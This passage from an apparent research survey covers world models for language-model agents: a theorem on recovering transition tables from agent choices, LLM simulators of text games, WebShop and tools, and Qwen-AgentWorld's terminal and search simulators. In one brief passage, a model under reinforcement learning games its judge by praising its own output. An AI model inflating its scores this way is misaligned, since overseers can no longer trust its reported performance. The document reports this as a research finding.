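For the red key, with δ = 0.1 and a depth of 100, this gives 0.017, compared with 0.045 from the original bound. But the second term does not shrink with depth, so the original bound is tighter beyond a depth of about 1,500. The certification algorithm takes the true transition probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it can confirm that an agent understands a known step but cannot be used to learn how an unfamiliar environment works.

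This local approach suits language-model agents better than a guarantee over all goals. Lu and colleagues point out that a web task often depends on one critical step, such as logging in, selecting the right version of a product or submitting the checkout form. Good results on most tasks give no assurance about such a step if those tasks rarely involve it.

### What the theorem means for language-model agents

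The Qwen team, which trained a language model to simulate terminals and browsers, appeals to the theorem, but the theorem does not favour keeping the world model inside the network. It defines an agent as whatever turns histories and goals into actions, which for a language-model agent includes the harness and any simulator the harness can run. If the network knows little about an environment but calls a good simulator before each action, the whole system can satisfy the regret bound, and the procedure will recover the simulator's transition table. Richens and colleagues take the result as a reason to build agents with explicit world models, since capable agents have to learn the dynamics anyway.

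The theorem also does not imply that the agent consults its model when it acts. The experimenter assembles the table by asking the agent many questions. A stored list of the right first action for every goal would pass the same test without making any predictions. Editing activations, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, can test whether a network uses its model, but it requires access to the network's internals. Richens and colleagues' procedure needs only the agent's choices, so it could in principle work on a model whose weights are private.

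Richens and colleagues also note that their procedure could underestimate what an agent knows if the agent has learned the dynamics but plans badly. An agent may also be competent without being general. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) starts from policies that are optimal for a single reward function, which contain only part of the information about their environment. The theorem does not rule out Brooks's claim for such specialists. Nor does it rule out the claim for agents that can easily try things and react to the results, because it concerns agents that must commit to one of two goals before they see any outcome.

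Some of the theorem's conditions fit poorly with the environments in which language models act. An agent that sends an email or deletes a file without a backup cannot return to the earlier state. Language models also usually sample their output from a probability distribution, whereas the theorem requires a deterministic policy. Cifuentes extended the theorem to random choices, provided that δ is below 0.5. Above that level, an agent could satisfy the regret bound by tossing a coin between LOW and HIGH every time, and its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Allowing random choices also loosens the error bound. For the red key, with 100 tries and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.032 to 0.054.

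Cifuentes also proved the result for partial observation, but only for goals that refer to the true state, including the parts the agent cannot see. Because these goals have no time limit, even an agent that cannot see the state can satisfy them by moving at random for long enough, and it may succeed without knowing that it has. It only needs to know which option is more likely to succeed, which is what the procedure extracts. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, the result can fail. For example, if every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs to know nothing about the dynamics. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

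### When the rules differ or change

The theorem assumes one fixed transition function, so it concerns new goals in a familiar environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose a lamp in the room lights up at the moment the bolt slides back. An agent whose transition table records that the two events happen together can plan for any goal in the room as it stands. But the table doesn't show whether the bolt switches on the lamp or the lamp's circuit releases the bolt, and the agent needs to know which if someone removes the bulb. Richens and Everitt had already shown in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of such changes must have learned a causal model of its environment.

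In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider agents that face several possible environments without being told which one they are in. For example, the room could have two versions, one with a lock for the red key and one with a lock for the blue key. The wrong key jams the lock for good, and a sign in the corridor names the right one. The room looks the same from inside in both versions, so an agent that reliably succeeds in both must remember the sign's message. Yamin and colleagues prove more generally that if two environments require different actions in the same state, a nearly optimal agent's memory must differ between them when it reaches that state.

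They also calculate how much the distributions of memory must differ, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If every good policy passes through the state, delay causes almost no loss, and the agent's overall shortfall is a tenth of the loss from choosing wrongly there, the difference must be at least 0.8. To conclude that the memory holds the transition function, we also need it to contain enough to predict how well each action would serve a range of one-step test goals. An experimenter can then decode the local dynamics from it.

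A language-model agent could therefore stop being competent if the line about the sign is dropped from a long context. Yamin and colleagues' result does not cover environments that change during an episode, because theirs are hidden but fixed throughout. In *EvoBelief* (2026), where the key that opens a door in a grid of rooms changes without notice partway through, an agent with a frozen world model rarely solved the tasks that depended on a hidden rule.

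## Language models as simulators of text games and an online shop

The theorem gives a way to infer a world model from an agent's choices. A more direct test replaces the environment with a language model. The agent sends the model an action, the model writes what happens next, and experimenters compare its reply with the real program's. Text games suit this test because the real program can respond to any action, including ones that no sensible player would try.

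Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic measurement of how well language models simulate text games in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* They recorded 76,369 transitions between states in 31 small games about everyday science, such as mixing paint or running a bath. For a sample of 2,954 transitions, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the full state of the game as structured data, the player's action and usually the game's rules, and asked for the next state. When the correct next state differed from the current one, GPT-4 predicted it correctly at most 59.9 percent of the time.

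GPT-4 predicted the direct results of an action, such as a tap turning on, better than the changes that followed from them, such as the cup under the tap filling with water. It correctly predicted up to 77.1 percent of the first kind of change but no more than 49.7 percent of the second. Its errors clustered in properties that require arithmetic, common sense or science, such as temperature. Four of the researchers also tried the task on the five games where GPT-4 had done worst. They averaged 80 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4, but the gap on other games is probably smaller, because GPT-4 had already got many of the transitions in this sample wrong.

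Wang and colleagues calculated that a simulator with 59.9 percent accuracy per step would have less than a 1 percent chance of getting ten steps in a row right, and concluded that language models were not yet reliable simulators. They did not run ten-step episodes. GPT-4 received the true state before every prediction, so the experiment could not show how an agent performs when it spends a whole episode inside a simulated game.

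### Simulation as a conversation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran whole episodes in *From Word to World*. They used five environments, four of which involve many steps.

| Environment | What the agent does | Training data | Does the simulator see the hidden starting state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | household chores | 40,000 episodes | yes |
| SciWorld | simple laboratory experiments | 40,000 episodes | yes |
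| TextWorld | adventure games in connected rooms | 40,000 episodes | no |
| WebShop | finds and buys a product on a mock shopping site | 70,000 episodes | no |
| StableToolBench | makes a single call to one of over 10,000 software tools | 160,000 calls | no |

The researchers treated an episode as a conversation between the agent, which acts, and the environment, which replies. The simulator takes the conversation up to the latest action and generates the next reply, plus a flag that is 1 if the task is now complete and 0 otherwise. The researchers collected training episodes by having GPT-4o act in the four multi-step environments, and kept both its failures and its successes. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the replies. For comparison, they prompted seven commercial models with either zero or three examples.

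The table shows how often the reply and the flag both matched the real ones exactly, in percent.

| Simulator | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
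| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

The fine-tuned Qwen model beat every prompted model in every environment, and extra examples did not close the gap. GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 to 20 examples, and with 50 it reached only 64 percent on ALFWorld. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

Part of the gap, though, has little to do with knowledge of how environments behave. With no examples, GPT-5 scored lower on ALFWorld than the much smaller GPT-4o mini, which got 45.2 percent. This is probably because GPT-5 worded its replies differently from the game, not because it knows less about kitchens. ALFWorld answers an invalid command with "Nothing happens", and a model is unlikely to guess that wording without seeing an example. Three examples nearly doubled GPT-5's score.

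Scoring by meaning can be too lenient. Li and colleagues also calculated BERTScore, which uses a neural network to measure how similar two texts are. On StableToolBench, the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 93.6 out of 100 even though fewer than half of its replies were exact. In one published example, the request was for the international codes of Japanese banks. The real tool listed codes such as ADCTJPJJXXX, while the simulator returned a tidy list of invented banks with codes such as 09876543. A simulator can't work out these codes from a rule, so it can only make them up unless they are in its weights or its context.

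### Why inaccurate steps can still add up to a useful episode

To test whole episodes, Li and colleagues calculated a consistency ratio for each agent. They took the actions the agent chose in the simulator and replayed them in the real environment, then divided the success rate of these replays by the agent's success rate in real play. They also recorded how often the agent succeeded inside the simulator.

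The table gives averages for the fine-tuned Qwen simulator, with the same seven commercial models now acting as agents. The second column is the one-step accuracy raised to the tenth power, which is the chance of ten correct steps in a row if errors are independent.

| Environment | Chance of ten exact replies in a row | Success in real environment | Success in simulator | Success on replay | Consistency ratio |
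|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.99 | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 0.87 | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 0.03 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 0.10 | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, reused the WebShop and TextWorld simulators and report that episodes there last around ten steps. If every inexact reply from the simulator ruined an episode, only about 10% of the successes in WebShop and 3% of those in TextWorld would survive. The measured ratios are 0.67 for WebShop and 0.92 for TextWorld.

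Many of the simulator's inexact replies differ from the real ones only in wording. In one TextWorld game, the agent examined a locked door. The real game replied "it is what it is, a wooden door", and the simulator replied "The wooden door looks well-built." In both versions, the agent then unlocked the door with the key. The simulator's reply counts as an error under exact-match scoring. The usual training method, supervised training on the next state, also rewards exact wording over equivalent meaning, as *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) points out.

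Other replies contain errors that don't matter for the task. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting from WebShop pages either some irrelevant products or the one product that the agent was about to choose. Exact match gives both versions a score of zero. BERTScore was higher for the page without the target product, at 0.97 against 0.86, because less of its text was missing. But the agent can buy the right product only on the other page.

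Agents also don't need everything a simulator predicts about the environment. The TextWorld instructions spell out the steps of the quest, including which room holds the milk and where to put it. In one SciWorld task, the agent had to find out whether tin melts above 50 degrees. It chose the right answer in both the real and the simulated run without heating the tin, so its success did not depend on whether the simulator could predict melting.

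The ratio is lenient because it compares overall success rates, so a lucky success on one task can make up for a failure on another. Huang and colleagues therefore calculated a pairwise ratio, the share of tasks solved in the real environment that the agent also solved on replay. One small agent, Qwen3-8B, solved 29 of 200 WebShop tasks in the real shop and 24 on replay, a ratio of 0.83. It solved only 10 tasks in both, which gives a pairwise ratio of 0.34. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, the pairwise ratios were 0.76 and 0.73, still far above a tenth.

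The ordinary ratio also varies with the experimental setup. With the same WebShop simulator, Li and colleagues measured 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for GPT-5, while Huang and colleagues measured 0.92 and 0.91. Huang and colleagues always took each model's most probable output, reasoning that random sampling can make a simulator look less consistent than it is. The average of 0.67 is therefore a rough figure. It is also the ratio of two averages, and averaging the seven agents' ratios directly gives 0.59.

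Success rates inside the simulators show that the two weaker environments fail differently. In WebShop, agents already did worse in the simulator than in the real shop, and replay lowered their success rate by less than two more percentage points. The simulator's main problem was therefore that it stopped agents from finishing tasks, and its occasional false successes mattered less. Li and colleagues' analysis of failures fits this. They estimate that in about 10 percent of cases the simulated shop cut off the list of available actions after the opening bracket, leaving the agent nothing valid to click. In another 5 percent or so, long episodes collapsed into repeated fragments of the instructions. Ordinary code could probably catch both faults.

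In TextWorld, the simulated games were too easy. GPT-4o mini won all of them, but only 69 percent of its action sequences worked in the real games. The gap is larger for weaker agents. Huang and colleagues tested a 0.6-billion-parameter agent that solved 85 of 200 games in the simulator and none in the real environment. Anyone comparing agents in this simulator would badly overrate the weak ones.

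To reduce such errors, Huang and colleagues changed what the simulator learns from. *RLVR-World* (2025) had already improved language world models with reinforcement learning, on text games and web navigation among other tasks. Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but their reward depends on how a predicted page would affect an agent's next decision:

reward = −| ℓ(predicted page) − ℓ(real page) |

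Here, ℓ is the average log-probability per token that a fixed reference model, after reading the page, gives to the next action in the recorded episode. A prediction scores badly if it hides the target product, which makes the recorded click less likely, or if it makes the right choice too obvious. After this training, exact match on WebShop was 79.2 percent instead of 79.1, but the pairwise ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.48 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.76 to 0.84 for GPT-4o, and barely moved for GPT-5. In TextWorld, the weakest agent's false successes fell from 85 to 19. Each version was trained only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

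### What improved the simulators

The amount of data a simulator needed depended on the environment. Simulators of ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld stopped improving after about 20,000 episodes, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to learn the main rules. Simulators of WebShop kept improving up to about 70,000 episodes, and those of StableToolBench were still improving at 160,000 calls. Larger models also simulated these two environments better. Terminals and browsers, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* simulates, are open-ended in the same way as WebShop and StableToolBench.

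When data was limited to 1,000 episodes per environment, a simulator trained on several environments together generally learned faster and ended up more accurate than simulators trained on each one separately. The benefit was especially clear on TextWorld and WebShop, while StableToolBench was the exception.

The variety of agents in the training data also mattered. Because GPT-4o had produced all the episodes, the simulators were less reliable for agents that behaved differently. The Qwen simulator's ratio for GPT-4o mini was 1.00 in ALFWorld, but 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute the lower ratios to weaker agents taking odd actions that lead outside the training data. To test this, they trained one SciWorld simulator on 4,000 episodes from GPT-4o and another on 1,000 episodes from each of four agents. GPT-4o mini's ratio was 0.49 with the first simulator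 and 0.81 with the second, although it was not one of the four agents.

This agrees with the results on Othello and Manhattan, where networks learned more from random moves than from expert ones, but it is weaker evidence. GPT-4o mini succeeds so rarely in SciWorld that the rise amounts to about eight extra tasks out of some 200. For the four agents that the mixed data did include, the average ratio was 0.81 with GPT-4o's episodes alone and 0.79 with the mixture. The ratio for one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, fell from 0.87 to 0.75.

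In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the simulator also received a list of facts that the agent couldn't see. For example, the list at the start of one ALFWorld task included a mug inside closed cabinet 3. The list removes most of the guesswork, because the simulator only has to apply the rules to a known state. It also helps explain why the ALFWorld simulators still worked in homes unlike those in their training data. The Qwen simulator's ratio was 0.94 for new layouts and 0.96 for new types of room. It's hard to tell how much the list contributed, because the environments without one differ in other ways too. The list also wasn't always accurate. In the published SciWorld example, the entries for the kitchen and the living room repeat the bathroom's description.

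WebShop has no such list, and its catalogue, with over a million product attributes, would not fit in a prompt. Li and colleagues instead started the simulated episode from real search results, and GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. Once it had the right products, the simulator handled product pages, options and checkout well enough, so most of the loss came from predicting search results. This is the paper's clearest evidence of where a language model can replace an environment. The model learned the shop's regular rules but had mostly not memorised the arbitrary facts in its catalogue.

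### Checking a purchase before making it

It makes sense for an agent to search the real shop but simulate a purchase before making it, because searching is harmless and buying is final. In WebShop, clicking "buy now" ends the episode even if the product is wrong. Li and colleagues let the agent check a purchase in the simulator first. If the simulator predicted success, the agent bought the product; otherwise it kept shopping. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed, by the number of checks it was allowed. The column for 50 checks appears only in the first version of the paper.

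| Agent | No checks | Up to 2 | Up to 4 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.0 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 29.4 | 25.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 21.1 | 23.6 | 23.6 | 23.1 | 25.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.0 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 28.0 | 27.5 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4 | 32.4 | 33.9 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 53.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 51.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 64.0 | 62.0 |

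Every agent did better with checks than without, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But most of the gains are small. On 200 tasks, a gain of two percentage points is four more correct purchases. GPT-4 Turbo improved far more than the others, and it improved most when limited to two checks. The researchers suggest that repeated checks fill the agent's context with unusual material and change its behavior, which makes the predictions less reliable and causes other mistakes.

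Checking a purchase requires much less of the simulator than simulating a whole episode. The agent has reached the product page through the real shop, so the simulator works from a real history and only has to predict whether this purchase would count as a success. This mostly means comparing the product with the instructions, which the agent could in principle do without help. The simulator's advantage may come from training on the outcomes of many earlier purchases.

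Huang and colleagues used the simulator at every step instead of only at checkout. The agent proposed five actions, the simulator predicted the page each would lead to, and the agent chose one of the actions. With the original simulator, this raised GPT-4o's success rate from 19 to 26 percent and Qwen3-8B's from 14.5 to 24 percent. Their retrained simulator added no more than 1.5 points to either rate. The method takes seven model calls per step, which matters if querying the real shop takes little time or compute.

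### Learning from simulated experience

A simulator can also produce training data for agents. Li and colleagues collected 1,000 successful episodes from the real environment and 1,000 from the simulator, and fine-tuned copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. The simulator's training data included GPT-4o's behaviour, so they used a different agent to generate both sets and avoid simply recovering that behaviour. In SciWorld, the agent trained on simulated episodes did as well as the one trained on real episodes, and an agent trained on all 2,000 did better than either. In WebShop, training on simulated episodes was also competitive with training on real ones.

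Building the simulators took 40,000 real episodes for SciWorld and 70,000 for WebShop, far more than the 1,000 that the simulated episodes replaced. The approach is worthwhile only if the simulator then generates much more data, or if it works for tasks where real episodes are scarce. The agent may also learn from false successes, because the success labels for the simulated episodes came from the simulator itself.

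In the last experiment, Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the agent on 1,000 episodes to predict the environment's replies. They then trained it to act, using 1,000 recorded episodes of another agent's actions and then reinforcement learning. Agents that went through the prediction stage had higher success rates on both ALFWorld and SciWorld than agents that skipped it, and the researchers reported a 15 percent gain on SciWorld.

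No simulator runs when such an agent acts, so whatever it gained from predicting the environment is in its weights. However, the comparison does not show that the agent uses those predictions to plan. The agents that skipped the first stage also trained less on the environment, so some of the first stage's benefit may have come from seeing more of the environment's text.

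## A language model trained to simulate terminals, browsers and search

The simulators of text games and an online shop each covered a small, closed world, but agents now do much of their work in more open ones, such as command lines and the web. In June 2026, Alibaba's Qwen team presented two language world models in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, one with 35 billion parameters and one with 397 billion. Each simulates seven kinds of software environment: terminals, code repositories, web search, Android phones, web browsers, desktop computers, and tool calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to services such as databases. For phones, browsers and desktops, the models read and write text descriptions of the screen instead of images.

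Real terminals and browsers already exist, and a virtual machine imitates a computer more reliably than a language model can. *False Prophets* (2026) makes this point but adds that language models adapt more easily to new scenarios. The Qwen team simulates them for similar reasons. Some systems are private or perform irreversible actions, and experimenters can tell a language model to create rare conditions. One prompt describes a computer with 2 GB of free disk space, where a large installation should download normally and then fail while unpacking.

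### Three stages of training

The team used more than 10 million trajectories, which are recorded sequences of actions and observations. Some came from machines the team set up for agents, and others from public terminal recordings or the company's earlier work on agents. Each trajectory begins with a system prompt that specifies the environment to simulate and the possible actions. The prompt may also give the initial state, such as the files and installed packages, and instructions on how the simulation should go.

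In the first stage, continual pre-training, the model learns to predict the text of these trajectories and of documents about fields such as law, medicine and industrial control. It needs the documents because simulating a hospital's information system, for example, takes medical knowledge. The model can learn almost nothing from some observations, such as when a tool repeats its input. The team left those in the context but trained on only 5 percent of their tokens.

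The second stage, supervised fine-tuning, teaches the model to reason about the next observation before writing it. A general-purpose reasoning model made three attempts at each of 10,250 predictions. The team kept the best attempt at each if it was good enough, which left 7,094 training examples.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on 92,308 trajectories. A language model judges each prediction, and for some of the data a program also checks whether the prediction is correct. The judge's scores count nine times as much as the program's. The model being trained began to raise its scores by adding praise for its own output, such as a statement that an operation had filled in every field correctly. The programs helped limit this because praise doesn't affect their checks.

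In one experiment, the team trained a model with only the third stage, using only terminal data. On the team's 100-point scale, its terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Its scores also rose in three kinds of environment it had not practised: from 20.2 to 32.0 on search, 52.0 to 63.5 on code repositories, and 53.5 to 58.5 on tool calls. The team concluded that the model had learned general knowledge about how environments respond to actions. But these gains appeared within the first ten training steps, and a model can learn little about search results from terminal sessions. The model probably learned mostly to apply what it already knew, or to write observations in the way the judge preferred.

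### Scoring predictions against real observations

To test the models, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 moments in real episodes where five models acted as agents on nine established sets of tasks. Each test item gives the simulator the true history up to one moment and the agent's next action. GPT-5.2 then compares the prediction with the real observation and rates it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality (including what matters without padding). The final score is the average rating rescaled to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 58 does not mean that 58 percent of predictions were correct. Because every item starts from a true history, the benchmark tests single steps, not rollouts.

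Exact matching would be unfair here, because no simulator can guess the time on another computer's clock. The judge therefore applies different standards to different content:

- Anything the history determines, such as the result of a calculation or the contents of a file the agent has written, must match exactly.
- Anything that was already on the machine, such as a software version or an existing file, need only be plausible and in the right format.
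- Details that change with every run, such as times and process numbers, need only have the right form and a sensible value.

This is a reasonable way to compare simulators, but it gives credit for plausible guesses. A simulator can score well by inventing a believable configuration file, but an agent that needs the real contents would still have to open the actual file.

The team checked whether the choice of judge mattered by having three models score the same predictions. Some gave higher scores than others, but they ranked the simulators in nearly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. The table gives scores for the four environments that don't involve screens and the average for all seven.

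| Simulator | Tool calls | Search | Terminal | Code repositories | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 397B, trained as a simulator | 68.24 | 37.82 | 57.73 | 68.49 | 58.71 |
| Qwen 397B, before this training | 68.31 | 30.81 | 55.30 | 64.44 | 54.74 |
| Qwen 35B, trained as a simulator | 64.79 | 36.69 | 53.96 | 65.63 | 56.39 |
| Qwen 35B, before this training | 57.87 | 25.98 | 46.13 | 47.58 | 47.73 |
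| GPT-5.4 | 70.10 | 37.26 | 53.69 | 66.29 | 58.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.93 | 35.14 | 59.18 | 64.10 | 56.59 |

Training helped the smaller model about twice as much as the larger one and brought it close to GPT-5.4. The larger model's lead over GPT-5.4 is less than half a point. Its training also used a judge with the same five dimensions as the benchmark, which probably gave it an advantage.

The team's second test avoids most of this problem by using programs to check specific abilities, such as reproducing an error or remembering an earlier change. GPT-5.4 scored 72.93 and the trained 397B model scored 67.12. Training raised the 397B model's overall score from 60.04 but lowered its search score from 63.50 to 58.95.

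*GlobeBench* (Saban, Bannur and colleagues, October 2026) is a stricter independent test. It ran 1,632 actions in working software and asked 20 models to predict each result. A prediction fails if any value is wrong. GPT-6 Astra passed 49.57 percent of the items, and no other model passed more than 28.13 percent. The 35B Qwen simulator came 15th with 14.46 percent, behind many newer general-purpose models. The researchers did not test the 397B version.

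The 20 models passed an average of 43.49 percent of items when the action changed nothing, but only 5.10 percent when it changed something the action did not name. GPT-4 had a similar weakness in the science games. However, nearly all of the hardest items in GlobeBench also have long histories, so the models may have failed partly because they lost track of earlier events.

### Why search is the hardest environment

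The best score on search, 37.82, is little more than half the best score on code repositories or tool calls. Search results depend on what is on the web that day, which no rule determines. The online shop had the same problem on a smaller scale, because its simulator could not predict what was in the catalogue.

Much of a terminal's output, by contrast, follows from what has already happened. In one example from *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the terminal had shown a short file, and several turns later the agent asked for its size. The simulator counted the characters one at a time, including the line breaks, and correctly answered 53 bytes. In another, it worked out that a server had never started because a program was missing, so a request to that server would return nothing and the next command in the chain would fail with a particular error.

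Reinforcement learning improved factuality more than any other dimension in relative terms, but factuality remained the weakest dimension, rising only from 2.03 to 2.26 out of 5 in the 35B model. Some of the changes in simulated search results were cosmetic. At one point in training, the simulator gave a film's page an address ending in tt2333444, and 100 steps later one ending in tt2988794. The team counts this as greater realism, but a more realistic address helps an agent only if it leads to the right page.

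### Practising in invented worlds

A search simulator can teach an agent to search without reproducing the real web. The Qwen team built 1,000 fictional worlds, each around a database of 300 to 500 rows. One world contains a ranking of smartphone sales in 2029, with real brands but invented models. The questions and their correct answers come from the database, and the simulator writes the search results and web pages that the agent reads.

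Because the facts are invented, an agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search. It also can't pick up false beliefs about the real world from the simulator's mistakes. The team told the simulator to make searching difficult by mixing relevant results with background material and never giving the full answer in the search snippets, so the agent had to open pages and combine information from several searches.

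The team then tested the agents on WideSearch, 200 tasks that involve filling in tables with facts from the real web. The score, F1, combines the share of an agent's table cells that are correct with the share of required cells it found. Training in the invented worlds raised the 35B agent's score from 34.0 to 50.3 percent. An agent trained on a live search engine reached 45.6 percent over the same 60 training steps. Simulated training raised a 397B agent's score by 3.9 points from 70.1 percent.

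After training, both 35B agents made fewer searches, about 3.5 per task instead of 5. The agent trained in simulation opened more full pages, 4.0 per task instead of 2.5, while the one trained on the live engine opened only 1.5, probably because real snippets often contained the answer. The advantage therefore seems to come from the planted difficulties. The comparison does not rule out that a program that shortened a live search engine's snippets would also teach an agent to open more full pages.

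In experiments on tool calls, the agent's gains depended on the instructions given to the simulator. When the 35B agent practised with a simulator that had no special instructions, its score fell from 32.4 to 31.5 on the Tool Decathlon benchmark and rose only from 21.5 to 24.6 on MCPMark. With detailed instructions, the scores reached 36.1 and 33.8. These instructions called for errors and incomplete results, but they also described the hidden contents of databases, the permission settings and the final state that would count as success, so the improvement could come from the added difficulty or from the added information. The team considers a detailed initial state essential and reports that both the simulation and the agent's gains get worse without one.

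The agent's gains also depended on the quality of the simulator. The team generated 4,000 simulated tasks in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that handles email, files and scheduling, and gave each a starting state based on real episodes. Practising with the trained 397B simulator raised the 35B agent's scores on two benchmarks from 65.4 to 69.7 and from 47.9 to 55.0. When the general-purpose model Qwen3.6-Plus was the simulator instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8, almost no gain. Qwen3.6-Plus had scored 50.81 on AgentWorldBench, about eight points below the trained simulator.

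For search, though, the simulator may not need to be a language model. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra, Selvam and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules and templates to generate fictional worlds, with articles about invented people and questions such as who is the sister of a friend of someone's parent. Four small language models trained in these worlds improved on all six benchmarks of real-world search questions. Training on real Wikipedia questions worked better on benchmarks that used the same 2018 version of Wikipedia, but its advantage shrank or disappeared on newer benchmarks.

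One kind of invented question, which described people by rare attributes, did harm. The agents could find the right article by copying the whole question into the search box, so they stopped breaking questions into steps.

### Why a flawed simulator can still teach

An agent can learn to open the full page even if everything on the page is fictional. Some kinds of simulator error also have no effect on training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the same task several times, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose three attempts should score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. A simulator that adds 0.1 to every score changes nothing, because each attempt's distance from the average stays the same. But if the simulator overrates only the second attempt, giving it 1.0, that attempt moves from below the average to the top, and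 training reinforces the wrong behaviour.

Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, write a simulated score as the true score plus a bias, which is the same every time the simulator scores that attempt, and random noise. If B is the largest bias and σ is the largest standard deviation of the noise, they show that

shortfall from the best possible agent ≤ ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

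where ε(T) is the ordinary error after T training steps. Smaller updates reduce the effect of the noise, but neither smaller updates nor longer training removes the effect of the bias. If the simulator consistently overrates some behaviour, the agent will learn it.

The Qwen team's invented search worlds avoided part of this problem because the correct answers came from the database. A mistake on a simulated page could mislead the agent but could not change those answers. When a simulator also supplies the scores, a few real executions can correct it.

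Yang and colleagues tested this on agents that write programs for machine-learning competitions. Running each program takes its own sandbox and computing time, so they had a language model predict the program's score instead. They also ran about 10 percent of the groups of attempts for real. They used the real scores to adjust the predicted ones and gave the real results more weight in training when the predictions were less reliable. The table shows the average percentile on the competitions' leaderboards for an agent with 9 billion parameters.

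| How the agent trained | GPU-hours | MLE-Dojo | DSBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | none | 9.6 | 23.9 |
| Every program run for real | 1,174 | 18.8 | 31.2 |
| Simulated scores only | 330 | 16.1 | 28.0 |
| Simulated scores, corrected | 349 | 21.6 | 32.8 |

The uncorrected simulator produced more than half of the gain from real execution. The correction provided the rest of the gain with only 19 more GPU-hours. Mixing in the real scores without the adjustments helped much less, with results of 16.8 and 29.5.

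*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulator's predictions can become less reliable as a model trains on them, if nobody corrects the simulator. The researchers trained a model to suggest better ways of training small language models. GPT-6 Sol predicted how well each suggestion would work, using the results of 100 real experiments as a guide. When the researchers tested pairs of suggestions in real experiments, they found that the predictions had ranked 72 percent of the pairs correctly early in training but only 37 percent by the end, which is worse than chance. Accuracy fell because the model had moved towards suggestions that GPT-6 Sol overrated. For example, one change to a training algorithm was predicted to help but did harm when tested, and suggestions of this kind grew from 30 to 79 percent of the total for one family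 of models.

Lin and colleagues fixed this by periodically running the suggestions with the highest predicted scores and adding the real results to GPT-6 Sol's context. Accuracy then stayed at 61 percent or above, and the share of that harmful suggestion fell to 8 percent. The average improvement was 17.06 units when they ran the top-rated suggestions, compared with 10.84 when they chose suggestions at random. Running the top-rated ones worked better because training is about to reinforce the overrated suggestions.

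### Keeping the state outside the model

A simulator that supplies a whole episode must also keep track of what the agent has done. If the agent deletes a file and the command prints nothing, a later attempt to read that file should still fail. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses another agent as the simulator. A language model first turns recorded episodes into a "worldbook" of rules, examples and possible actions. During a simulation, another model consults the worldbook and a separate record of the current state, then proposes an observation and any changes to the state. Ordinary code checks the changes before saving them.

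On AgentWorldBench's terminal items, this system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 55.76 to 65.42. The difference was far larger in whole episodes of ALFWorld, the household game. The table shows the percentage of tasks the same agent completed.

| Simulator | Real game | Simulated game | Simulated actions replayed in the real game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with a prompt | 93 | 97 | 3 |
| Worldbook and saved state | 93 | 88 | 85 |

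A simulator can be consistent with itself and still mislead an agent about the real environment. In one episode, the agent tried to put down a tissue box using a command the game doesn't support. The prompted model reported success and stayed consistent with that mistake for the rest of the episode, so the agent completed a task it would have failed in the real game. The system with the worldbook left the box in the agent's hands, and the agent then found the right command.

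Experimenters can also write the rules for the simulator. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, describe each environment in a single text file that lists the objects, their state, the possible actions and what each action changes. In one example, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods so they can each listen to a podcast with one earbud. The file specifies that the colleague's AirPods must be paired before they can connect, and that switching to mono sound pauses the podcast. The simulator, Claude Opus 4.5, reads and applies these rules, while the agent has to discover them as it goes.

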